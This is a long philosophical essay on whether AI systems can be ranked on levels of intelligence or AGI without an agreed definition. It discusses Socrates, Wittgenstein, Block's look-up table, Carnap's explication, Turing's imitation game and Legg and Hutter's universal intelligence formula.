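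Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, defends Plato by appealing to his view that people know something only if they can explain it. Someone who reliably picks out brave soldiers but can't say what makes them brave has true beliefs about courage, not knowledge. On this reading (A) is reasonable, and (B) doesn't follow from it. An enquirer needs only reasonable confidence that some of her examples are genuine. She can look for what they share and use the result to discard the wrong ones. By that standard, people can sensibly rank AI systems before anyone defines intelligence, as long as they are willing to revise the ranking later.

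Other scholars think Socrates never held the strict principle. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith read him as saying that people may know a few instances without a definition but need one to judge in general, as an expert would. On a more recent reading, the question "What is courage?" starts two investigations, into the concept and into what causes people to be courageous. Wolfsdorf thinks Socrates did hold the strict principle, at least in the dialogues about definitions, and agrees with Prior that it isn't an obvious mistake.

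Wolfsdorf still worries that a scientist who generalises from samples needs most of them to be genuine, and that Socrates had no such collection of virtuous acts. Socrates hardly tried to assemble one, either. Wolfsdorf counts 25 proposed definitions in six dialogues and finds only one case, about courage, in which Socrates lists several examples and asks what they have in common.

### Family resemblance and clear cases

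Prior points out that Geach's view owes something to Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asked what all games have in common. Many have winners, but a child throwing a ball against a wall can't win. Chess takes skill, while some card games are mostly luck. Wittgenstein concluded that no single feature is shared by all games. Their similarities overlap, like those of relatives who have the same nose or the same walk but no trait common to the whole family. He called this family resemblance. People learn the word "game" from examples and use it well.

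If intelligence is like this, the makers of level scales lack a definition because there isn't one to find. People could still recognise clear cases, for example that an engineer working out why a bridge is swaying is using intelligence and a doorstop isn't.

New cases are harder to classify, because anything resembles anything else in some respect. A chatbot resembles a person in its conversation and a calculator in its hardware, and somebody has to decide which resemblance matters. Family resemblance also doesn't rank the members of a category. Chess and football are both clearly games, but it would be odd to ask which is more of a game.

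### An argument from clear cases

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current AI systems already have general intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their view that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" but that people can recognise clear cases without one. Their clear cases are humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it even though they calculate better than any human.

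Chen and his co-authors then say they think the same kind of evidence for understanding should count for machines as for people. People infer that others understand from their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. This evidence accumulates, and no single test is decisive.

The article sorts this evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson, who described it for the University of California San Diego. The lowest tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier covers gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier covers revolutionary scientific discoveries. According to the article, the best language models have passed the first two. These tiers closely resemble a scale of levels, although the argument began by setting exact thresholds aside.

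The article doesn't quite do without a definition, either. It starts from an informal one, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed that Chen and his co-authors define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet call it an "anthropocentric bias" when critics say that some human tasks need a body. *Turing cycles* (2026) complains that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because a bright ten-year-old presumably has general intelligence without being able to do almost everything a capable adult can.

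Several critics accept that humans are intelligent and calculators aren't, but reject the conclusion about AI. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, say that such claims rest on confusing high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. These critics agree with Chen's group about the clear cases but disagree about what makes them clear, and whether a chatbot counts as intelligent depends on the answer. Clear cases therefore can't settle the question without an account of which of their features matter.

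### Block's look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour in this way. A quick look is enough to identify an apple in a shop, he says, but it wouldn't be if we knew that skilled people had spent years making imitation fruit. Similarly, good conversation is strong evidence of intelligence in an unaided human, because we know roughly where human conversation comes from. Engineers have built language models to produce humanlike text, so Maudlin thinks it isn't bias to ask for more evidence in their case.

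Maudlin's main example is a look-up table that could hold any conversation without having any intelligence. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) explained how one would work. Programmers would list every conversation two people could type in an hour. The list would be enormous but finite, because people can type only so many things in that time. The programmers would then keep the conversations in which one party's replies all make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

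When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine narrows the list to conversations that match everything so far, and picks again. It would do well in Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text. Yet Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

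Nobody could build this machine. Even with only two sensible choices for each next word, a 1,000-word conversation could go about 10^301 ways, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. But Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle, because he is attacking the idea that the capacity to reply sensibly is enough for intelligence, and one possible exception would refute that.

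Block also doesn't need a definition of intelligence to make his point. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, he says, we could reject it without having a better one. He and Maudlin argue as Geach recommends, by relying on an example they expect everyone to accept.

Not everyone accepts Block's argument. Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, imagines a gigantic book that gives the best response to any situation, and calls it "obviously" intelligent. Vastola thinks such a book seems strange because real minds have limited space, time and information, so they must learn general rules rather than store every answer. *Behaviorism and psychologism* agrees with Block that his machine isn't intelligent, but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows this.

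Vastola's book is more capable than Block's machine, which only has to sound like Aunt Bertha. Still, Vastola thinks stored answers could amount to great intelligence, while Block thinks they couldn't amount to any. If they also don't agree on a criterion for intelligence, they are in the position Geach thought hopeless.

Block says he uses "intelligent" to mean something close to being able to think at all, not in the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do, not how it does it. A table that held good answers to all their tasks could therefore get a high level. For many purposes that would be right, since a company that needs a contract translated may not care whether the translator thinks. But the level would then measure capability, and calling it a measure of intelligence in Block's sense would be misleading.

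### The Wright brothers and the definition of flight

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who helped write DeepMind's levels and later moved to Anthropic, doubts that the definition matters much. In *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, Sohl-Dickstein (2025) called the question interesting but almost irrelevant when a listener at a talk asked what AGI was, and compared it with asking when machines first flew.

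Sohl-Dickstein's slides list five stages in the development of flight. A machine glided 100 metres in 1901 and 180 metres in 1902. In 1903 one flew under power for 59 seconds in a straight line and crashed. In 1904 one flew for five minutes and could steer in circles, and in 1905 one flew for 38 minutes with full control. People could once have argued at length about which of these counted as flying. That question now seems silly, and Sohl-Dickstein expects the question of what counts as AGI to seem silly too. Vastola, who heard a version of the talk, identifies the inventors as the Wright brothers and adds that a precise definition of flying probably wouldn't have helped them.

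The comparison shows that people can make progress, and recognise it, without a definition. But the Wrights had measures that nobody disputed. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates says that people who disagree about which of two things is larger can settle the matter by measuring them. He adds that disagreements about right and wrong make people enemies because they have no such procedure. A tape measure could settle a dispute about how far an aircraft had flown.

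The early aircraft were also easy to rank because each outperformed the one before on the measures listed. Later aircraft are harder to compare. Whether a helicopter or an airliner flies better depends on the purpose of the flight, such as hovering or crossing an ocean.

Deciding whether the Wright brothers were first requires a definition of what they achieved, even if engineers didn't need one to build the aircraft. People had flown in balloons since 1783, so Vastola credits the brothers with the first engine-powered, heavier-than-air aircraft capable of sustained, controlled flight.

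In Sohl-Dickstein's talk, the closest AI equivalent to distance or flight time comes from a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR timed people on a range of software tasks and then found the length of task that each AI model could complete about half the time. That length was doubling roughly every seven months. The measure is useful, but it depends on the choice of tasks, whereas timing a flight doesn't require anyone to choose a representative sample.

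Someone in the audience asked whether benchmarks correspond to what people care about. Sohl-Dickstein couldn't entirely rule out a mismatch, but replied that AI was improving quickly on all sorts of benchmarks, not just one. He added that people who insist something is missing, but can't quantify it, have a high burden of proof. This seems a fair reply to someone who denies that AI has improved. It is a weaker defence of levels, because the people who choose the tasks should also give a reason to think those tasks cover general intelligence.

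The period in which the definition matters may also last longer for AI than it did for aircraft. Flying is one ability, while general intelligence is supposed to involve many, and systems with uneven abilities acquire them at very different times. It already seems silly to ask whether AI can prove a new theorem, but in 2026 people were still arguing about whether AGI had arrived. Sohl-Dickstein's slides suggest that a system is AGI when the precise definition seems irrelevant, and by that rule AGI had not yet arrived.

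In Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also appeal to hindsight, predicting that people will recognise the models of 2023 as the first AGI, just as people now recognise ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer. But they explain ENIAC's status by a criterion: users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which the earlier Differential Analyzer lacked. People could classify ENIAC in hindsight partly because computer scientists had worked out what "general-purpose" should mean.

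### Recognising, ranking and drawing a threshold

Much of this debate conflates recognising clear cases, ranking two systems and drawing a threshold. People can have one of these abilities without the others. Most of us recognise Shakespeare and Mozart as great artists but don't know how to rank them. A child can lay two sticks side by side and see which is longer without knowing how long a stick has to be to count as "long".

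The sticks also show that the key premise of the strong presupposition argument is false as a general rule. The child has no definition of length, but she can rank the sticks by length because she has a procedure that everyone accepts. To rank things without such a procedure, people need either dominance or a choice of weights.

Setting a threshold requires a further decision. Even a perfect ranking of everyone by height doesn't determine where "tall" begins, so an airline that wants tall cabin crew has to pick a number. Sohl-Dickstein can reasonably say that the exact line won't matter in fifty years, but people whose decisions depend on it can't wait that long. While some of Microsoft's rights lasted only until AGI, for example, Microsoft and OpenAI needed to know when AGI had been reached.

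Chen and his co-authors use clear cases to judge a disputed one, so they must assume something about where the boundary runs. Sohl-Dickstein's aircraft example supports the claim that AI is improving, which concerns ranking, but it doesn't show how to place a system at a level. DeepMind's scale requires both a ranking and five thresholds. Recognising clear cases helps most at the ends of the scale, where a calculator belongs at Level 0 and perhaps a system that beats everyone at everything belongs at Level 5. It helps least with the line people were arguing about in 2026, between Emerging and Competent.

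### Carnap's explication

One way to handle a vague term like "intelligence" is explication, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Explication means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to be used in its place, though the two needn't match in every case. It should also be exact, fruitful (it helps people state general laws) and, other things being equal, simple.

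One of Carnap's examples was "fish". People once used the word for almost any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excluded whales. The narrower concept let them say more about the animals it covered, because those animals share a good deal besides living in water. They had not discovered that everyone was wrong about what the word meant.

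Carnap also distinguished concepts that classify things, such as "warm", from concepts that compare them, such as "warmer", and concepts that assign them numbers, such as "temperature". So someone could explicate "more intelligent than" without first explicating "intelligent" or ever producing a number.

If level scales are explications, their makers need a purpose rather than a prior definition of intelligence, and critics should ask how well the scale serves that purpose. DeepMind's levels do fairly well on similarity, because they match much of what people mean by AGI. They do badly on exactness as long as the tasks and the pass mark are missing. Whether they are fruitful is an empirical question. A level would be fruitful if, for example, knowing it helped someone predict how a system would do on tasks outside the test or how many jobs it could take over.

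P. F. Strawson objected that this approach changes the subject. He thought that a scientific replacement for an ordinary concept doesn't help someone who is puzzled by the original. A person who asks whether a chatbot is really intelligent might likewise find the answer "It's at Level 1" unhelpful. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which is handy for many jobs, but that some jobs need a special instrument. His reply seems good as long as people remember which meaning of a word is in use. They can be misled when a company defines AGI for a narrow purpose and then announces it to a public that understands the term in its ordinary sense.

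### Gallie's contested concepts

Carnap's approach works best when people can agree on a purpose. W. B. Gallie's 1956 paper *Essentially Contested Concepts* describes terms, such as "art" and "democracy", for which people will probably never agree on one. People use such a term to praise an achievement that has several parts, and they can reasonably disagree about how much each part contributes. The achievement can also change in ways that nobody can predict. Each side knows that others use the term differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

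Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary sport whose champions are the team that plays best, with no points or referees to settle which team that is. Each team has its own style, and its supporters think that style is what the game is really about. The supporters are all arguing about how to play the same game well, so they aren't confused or just using one word for different things.

Intelligence fits much of this description. Calling something intelligent is usually praise. The word covers varied abilities, and weighting them differently can change which system ranks higher, as the two invented systems illustrated. Chatbots are also a development that few people foresaw when they learned the word.

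"AGI" is less clearly an essentially contested concept. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, writes that people in AI hotly debate what the term means, or whether it means anything coherent, while large companies and governments make decisions based on what they expect from it. Gallie counted a concept as essentially contested only when its rival users look back to a shared example whose achievement they all accept. Humans might be that example for intelligence, but nobody has an agreed example of an AGI. Some of the dispute may therefore be ordinary ambiguity, which people could clear up by saying which definition they mean.

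To the extent that intelligence is essentially contested, better tests won't produce a scale that everyone accepts, because people who agreed completely about the results would still disagree about how to weight them. Levels could still be useful to people who share a set of weights, but no single scale would be neutral. Gallie thought rivalry could raise standards, since each side has to keep improving to win over the others' supporters. That would be a reason to want several competing scales with openly stated weights instead of one official scale.

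## How has AI research managed without an agreed definition?

AI researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, and most have worked without an agreed definition. They have replaced the question with a test, relied on people's judgements about other people, or built programs that do particular things. Alan Turing faced the problem before the field had a name.

### Turing's imitation game

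In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think, and noted that the discussion should begin by defining "machine" and "think". But if the definitions had to follow ordinary usage, an opinion poll could settle the question. Turing found this absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

In Turing's game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he gives the woman's part to a man, which is closer to the version most people know, where a judge has to tell a machine from a person.

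Typing hides the players' looks and voices, so the machine doesn't need artificial skin. It also lets the interrogator ask about almost anything. Turing's examples include a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a chess problem and the sum 34957 + 70764. The answer to the sum takes about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. The error may be deliberate, because Turing later says that a machine playing the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

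Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he proposed replacing it with the imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a computer from a person by questioning both. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. He accepted that people would disagree about whether the game was a fair replacement, and he spent much of his 1950 paper answering those who still wanted to ask the original question.

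Turing also accepted that a machine might think so differently from people that it would lose the imitation game. A person pretending to be a computer would lose too, because people are slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. He called this objection very strong, but said it needn't trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, later called the test one-sided for this reason. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that a machine that passes is certainly intelligent, but one that fails may just not know enough about humans to imitate them.

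The game gave researchers something they could test without a definition. But it tests how well a machine passes for human with a particular audience, and somebody still has to choose the audience, the time limit and the pass mark. McCarthy wanted a knowledgeable observer, since some people are easily led to believe that "a rather dumb program" is intelligent. If Block is right about his look-up table, even a machine that wins might have no intelligence. The game also can't measure anything above human level. A machine that could do a company's yearly accounts in a second would have to hide this to win, so the game couldn't distinguish DeepMind's "Exceptional" level from its "Superhuman" one.

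### Using humans as the standard

The field got its name from a funding request. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten men work on the subject for two months. They started from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They listed problems to work on, such as language, abstraction, self-improvement and creativity, without first providing those descriptions. Under this plan, researchers could start without a precise account of intelligence and would develop one through their work.

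A mailing list attached to the proposal comes closer to a definition. It describes the problem as making a machine behave in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The list seems to date from after the workshop, since it includes people who had taken part. In 1968 Marvin Minsky, another of the proposers, similarly defined AI as the science of getting machines to do what would take intelligence "if done by men" (quoted in Rapaport 2020, *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*).

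This was a convenient place to start because people already judge one another's intelligence. But a task that takes intelligence for a person may take none for a machine. Most of us would be impressed by a child who multiplied ten-digit numbers in her head, but not by a calculator that did the same.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), proposed as a scientific hypothesis that a "physical symbol system", roughly a machine that stores symbols and has processes for changing them, has the necessary and sufficient means for "general intelligent action". They used humans as the standard, and meant action with the same scope as human action. Such a system behaves in ways that suit its ends and adapts to its surroundings in any real situation, "within some limits of speed and complexity". They denied that there is any single "intelligence principle",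 and thought we can recognise intelligent behaviour by its effects.

Newell and Simon compared their hypothesis with the doctrine that all living things are made of cells. Biologists can state that doctrine in a sentence, with only a vague idea of how big a cell is, yet it greatly influenced biology. Likewise, a rough idea of intelligence might be enough to start a research programme, but it is less clear that it is enough to test the hypothesis. An impressive machine that wasn't a symbol system would refute the hypothesis only if it showed general intelligent action, and two people who set the limits of speed and complexity differently could disagree about whether it did.

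McCarthy called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", but wrote in 2007 that there was not yet a solid definition that didn't depend on human intelligence, because researchers couldn't say in general which kinds of computation they wanted to call intelligent. They understood some of the mechanisms of intelligence but not others, so McCarthy rejected the yes-or-no question of whether a machine is intelligent. He suggested calling programs "somewhat intelligent" if they did impressive things with the mechanisms that researchers understood.

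He also doubted that human tests would work for machines. In children, the ability to repeat a long string of digits goes along with other intellectual abilities, but even a very limited computer can repeat one. The programs of the time had some abilities that children don't develop until their teens, and lacked some that two-year-olds have. It would be hard to assign such a program an age, or any other single level.

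Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems, though what is hard for a person may be easy for a computer. He later called words like "intelligence" "suitcase words", because people pack many different mental processes into them. If he was right, looking for a single definition is probably a mistake, but it is also unclear what a single benchmark level would measure.

### Did vagueness help?

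In 2016, a panel of researchers writing for Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) suggested that the field had probably benefited from having no exact definition of AI that everyone accepted. AI100's *Defining AI (Annotated)* (2021) reproduces the passage. This tentative claim concerns a definition of AI, not of intelligence, and the only evidence the panel gave was that researchers had a rough sense of direction and an urge to "get on with it". The panel went on to say that "a definition remains important", and adopted one from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who called intelligence the quality that lets something "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment".

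The panel's suggestion is still plausible. Someone building a speech recogniser can count its mistakes without deciding whether recognising speech takes intelligence. An official definition based on logical reasoning, for instance, might have discouraged work on neural networks.

Comparing different kinds of system is harder without an agreed definition. The AI100 panel put thermostats, calculators, animal brains and human brains on one "multi-dimensional spectrum", and said that a calculator differs from a human brain in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. This comparison is easy because the brain is far more general, and hardly anyone thinks the calculator's speed at arithmetic matters more. The panel's definition wouldn't help much in comparing two modern AI systems if one were faster and the other more autonomous.

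### Seventy definitions

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) thought the pessimism about definitions had gone too far. Their paper *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* gathers about 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They argued that many of these express the same idea in different words. They found three common features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with its surroundings, it has to do with succeeding at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and surroundings. They combined these into their own definition, on which intelligence is how well an agent can achieve its goals across many different environments.

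This summary is reasonable, but some of the people quoted would probably object to it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time. The psychologist Howard Gardner's definition refers to problems and products that a culture values. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence operationally, as whatever intelligence tests measure. The AI researcher Roger Schank said it "means getting better over time".

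These differences can change a ranking. Suppose one program plays fifty games well but never improves, while another starts badly at all fifty but gets better every week. At the start, the first program achieves its goals in more environments, but only the second is intelligent by Schank's definition. Legg and Hutter say their definition includes learning implicitly, since learning helps an agent succeed in many environments. It does help, but an agent can also succeed because its makers prepared it for those environments.

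Legg and Hutter acknowledge that it is hard to argue that any one definition of intelligence is objectively correct. They prefer theirs because it is concise and general. It is too general to specify which environments count or how much, so their formal version has to assign each environment a weight.

### Wang's criteria and his critics

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, distinguishes a dictionary definition, which describes how people use a word, from a working definition, which gives researchers a goal. He judges working definitions by Carnap's four requirements for an explication: similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. For intelligence, similarity means that the definition should cover a normal human, leave room for intelligent animals, machines and aliens, and exclude ordinary programs for sorting or arithmetic.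 Exactness means that the definition should not use other vague words, such as "mind" or "thinking", unless it explains those too. Fruitfulness means that researchers can use the definition to decide which features of human intelligence to reproduce and which to ignore.

Wang defines intelligence as adaptation "with insufficient knowledge and resources", so a system shows intelligence when it has to cope without enough information or time, not when it carries out a ready-made procedure. Block's look-up table would presumably not count as intelligent, because it always has an answer stored.

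Wang agrees that research can't wait for everyone to accept a definition. But he thinks that people who mean different things by "AI" have little chance of agreeing on benchmarks or milestones. He also argues that every researcher in the field relies on a definition, since even those who think the discussion is a waste of time adopt one implicitly when they choose a goal and a way to evaluate their results. This is close to the weak form of the presupposition argument. It seems right about anyone who claims to be building general intelligence, but less so about someone who only wants a better spam filter and calls it AI for marketing purposes.

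The four criteria alone don't determine which definition is best. One definition may be simpler and another more fruitful. Wang says that researchers will weigh the criteria differently, and his critics did. Peter Stone, the lead author of the AI100 report, says in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI* (2020) that Wang's definition isn't exact enough, because a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to understand it. He accepts it as one definition among many, but not as the only one. He wants a "big tent" in which different definitions coexist, and warns that a narrow definition can exclude worthwhile research.

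Wang also quoted the worry that policymakers can't assess AI without a clear definition of it. Stone replies that AI isn't one thing, so governments should regulate it sector by sector. A hospital regulator could then check whether a program diagnoses pneumonia accurately without assessing its general intelligence. Stone's approach works well for a research field, which can investigate many things at once, but it is harder to apply to a scale of levels, which has to give a system one place. Someone who agreed with Stone would probably want several scales.

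Rapaport complains that Wang has defined "intelligence" and left out "artificial". He would replace both words and call the field "computational cognition", the study of how much of cognition computers can reproduce. By cognition he means language, learning, memory, perception, planning and emotion, among other things. Wang would object that these terms are vague too, but Rapaport expects researchers to make each one precise as they learn more about it. He points out that scientists first conceived of atoms as indivisible and later found that they weren't. He thinks one-sentence definitions are only good for dictionaries and quick overviews.

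A third reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks slightly more weight than Wang's definition does, which would better fit how we talk about animals and human experts. We call a surgeon an expert mainly because her operations succeed, not because she copes well with too little information. DeepMind's levels go much further, since their performance rows measure only success.

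### Do the goalposts move?

Rapaport also quotes the computer scientist Bertram Raphael, who used "AI" as a label for whatever problems people "do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". By that definition, a problem stops being AI once someone solves it. AI100 calls this the "AI effect", in which people get used to a technology and stop thinking of it as AI. Many AI researchers complain that critics do the same with intelligence, by changing the criteria whenever a machine meets them.

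In 1950, Turing was already answering claims that machines would never do certain things, such as learn from experience, have a sense of humour or enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought the people making these claims were generalising from the simple machines they had seen. He also noticed that explaining how a machine could do one of these things didn't impress them much, because they found any mechanical method "rather base".

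The usual example is chess, which Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes as a proxy for thinking until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 and chess suddenly mattered less. The article also mentions the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once a machine acquires it, so that humans can stay special.

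The same article reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 "decisively passed the Turing test" in 2025, and that this barely made the news. The writer, Deni Ellis Béchard, has a friend who thought most people from 1995 would call today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman, if they could see it. The friend may well be right. But people in 1995 had never seen a machine that could hold a good conversation, so they had little reason to wonder whether one could do that and still lack other human abilities.

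The reply to the complaint is that a task can turn out to have been a poor sign of intelligence. McCarthy, who spent his career trying to build intelligent machines and had no obvious wish to keep humans special, made this reply about chess. He wrote that chess programs substituted "large amounts of computation for understanding". Another researcher, Alexander Kronrod, had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance. McCarthy objected that people had turned computer chess into a competition, as if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

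This reply is quite convincing for Deep Blue. Chess seemed important because people expected a machine that could play it well to have abilities that were useful elsewhere, and Deep Blue didn't have them. McCarthy also said in advance what he thought Go programs lacked. In 2007 he wrote that they were still very bad because they couldn't divide a position into parts and analyse how the parts interact, as human players do. He expected researchers to overcome this "scandalous weakness" sooner or later, and within about ten years AlphaGo was beating the world's best players, so anyone who wanted to dismiss Go as well needed a new reason.

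The Turing test is harder to dismiss in the same way, because typed questions can cover almost any subject. McCarthy himself had said that a machine which passed "should certainly be considered intelligent". He did specify a knowledgeable observer, so he could fairly have asked who GPT-4.5's judges were and how much they knew about chatbots, especially as he had raised the issue years before. It would be less fair to decide, only after a machine had become good at conversation, that conversation had never mattered.

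Moving the goalposts after a machine succeeds at a task is generally fair if critics can name something the task was supposed to indicate and show that the machine lacks it. Critics of Deep Blue can do this easily. But this test works only if people agree on what the task was supposed to indicate, and often nobody wrote that down. People who remember chess as a proxy for intelligence then have no way to settle the dispute with those who remember it as an interesting game.

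### The term "AGI" and claims of human-level ability

Disappointment with chess also helped to popularise the term "AGI". Gubrud introduced it in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, but it spread in the 2000s. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, some researchers thought their colleagues were concentrating too much on single tasks and had lost sight of the original goal, a broadly capable machine, and "AGI" gave them a name for that goal.

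Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI when the term "artificial general intelligence" came into use, regarded it as "a pejorative" because it implied that everyone else's research was trivial. Some of that research, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped to make AI more capable. Stone sees no need for the term either, since "AI" already covers both broad and narrow work. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubts that general intelligence exists. She argues that abilities can interfere with each other. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly partly because their brains are changing so much, but this also makes them poor at long-term planning.

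The new name didn't come with a fixed standard, and the standard has sometimes become easier to meet. In 1970, Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, tell jokes, play office politics, "grease a car" and "have a fight". The last two require a body. But robots continued to struggle with things people find easy, such as folding laundry and turning doorknobs, while computers did well at mathematics that people find hard, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI then dropped physical tasks and covered only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

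In the open letter *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*, AI researcher Andrew Ng worries that the easiest way might be "to redefine what the term means". He recalls a robot that recognised itself in a mirror. Researchers can reasonably define self-awareness that way for an experiment, but journalists reported that the robot had been proved intelligent and self-aware, and their readers took the words in the ordinary sense. Ng still thinks a careful, widely agreed definition could give the field a clear milestone.

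Without an agreed definition, claims that AI has reached human level have been hard to settle. Microsoft researchers said in 2023 that GPT-4 showed "sparks of AGI", and some well-known computer scientists said AGI had already arrived. Ng, who understood AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, thought it was at least decades away. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2024 that people would probably not even agree on the year it arrived. Engineers could still build better systems because they could judge each one by the job it was meant to do. People could see that Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov without agreeing on what intelligence was, but they had no similar way to check whether GPT-4 had shown a spark of AGI.

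## What happens when intelligence is defined before it is tested?

Critics of level scales want intelligence to be defined before it is tested. At least two research programmes have tried this. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned their one-sentence summary of about 70 definitions into a formula. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defined intelligence as efficiency at learning and built a set of puzzles to measure it.

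### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) describes an agent interacting with an environment. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent chooses an action. Almost any game, puzzle or exam can take this form. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one, but a good agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess.

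The universal intelligence of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so an environment that takes 2 bits to describe has a weight of 1/4 and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

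The weights can't all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. A complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. Weighting environments by simplicity rewards agents, on average, for making the simpler guess. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor.

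Suppose there were only three environments. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever it does something different from last time. In the second, it can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and earn a larger one on the way down. The third is chess. All three examples are Legg and Hutter's, but the numbers below are invented. A real description of chess would take far more than 10 bits. Agent A is a modest general learner, and agent B is a chess program.

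| Environment | Shortest program | Weight | A's expected reward | B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Slide | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

A scores 0.8 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.275. B scores 0.1 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 1/8 + 1 × 1/1,024, or about 0.038. Perfect chess adds less than 0.001 to B's total. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that records which actions have led to rewards, because that program can learn a little in almost any environment.

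Nobody can calculate the real sum, because it has infinitely many terms and no program can work out K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those may run forever, and there is no general way to tell which.

Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test, and compare it with the definition of randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check for every possible pattern. If they defined it as a sequence that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter would rather keep the strong definition and look for better tests, for example by generating environments at random and weighting each result by the length of the environment's program.

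This seems a good reply, but it doesn't help much with levels, which compare AI systems with people. Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses, so they wonder whether people would do much better than some machine-learning algorithms.

### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

A program's length depends on the programming language, so K depends on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose a second machine has chess built in as a short command but needs a long program to describe the alternating environment. Chess now takes 2 bits and alternating takes 10. A's score falls to about 0.076, while B's rises to about 0.263. The chess program is now well ahead, although neither agent has changed. The ranking of the two invented systems reversed in the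 same way when the weights on their abilities changed.

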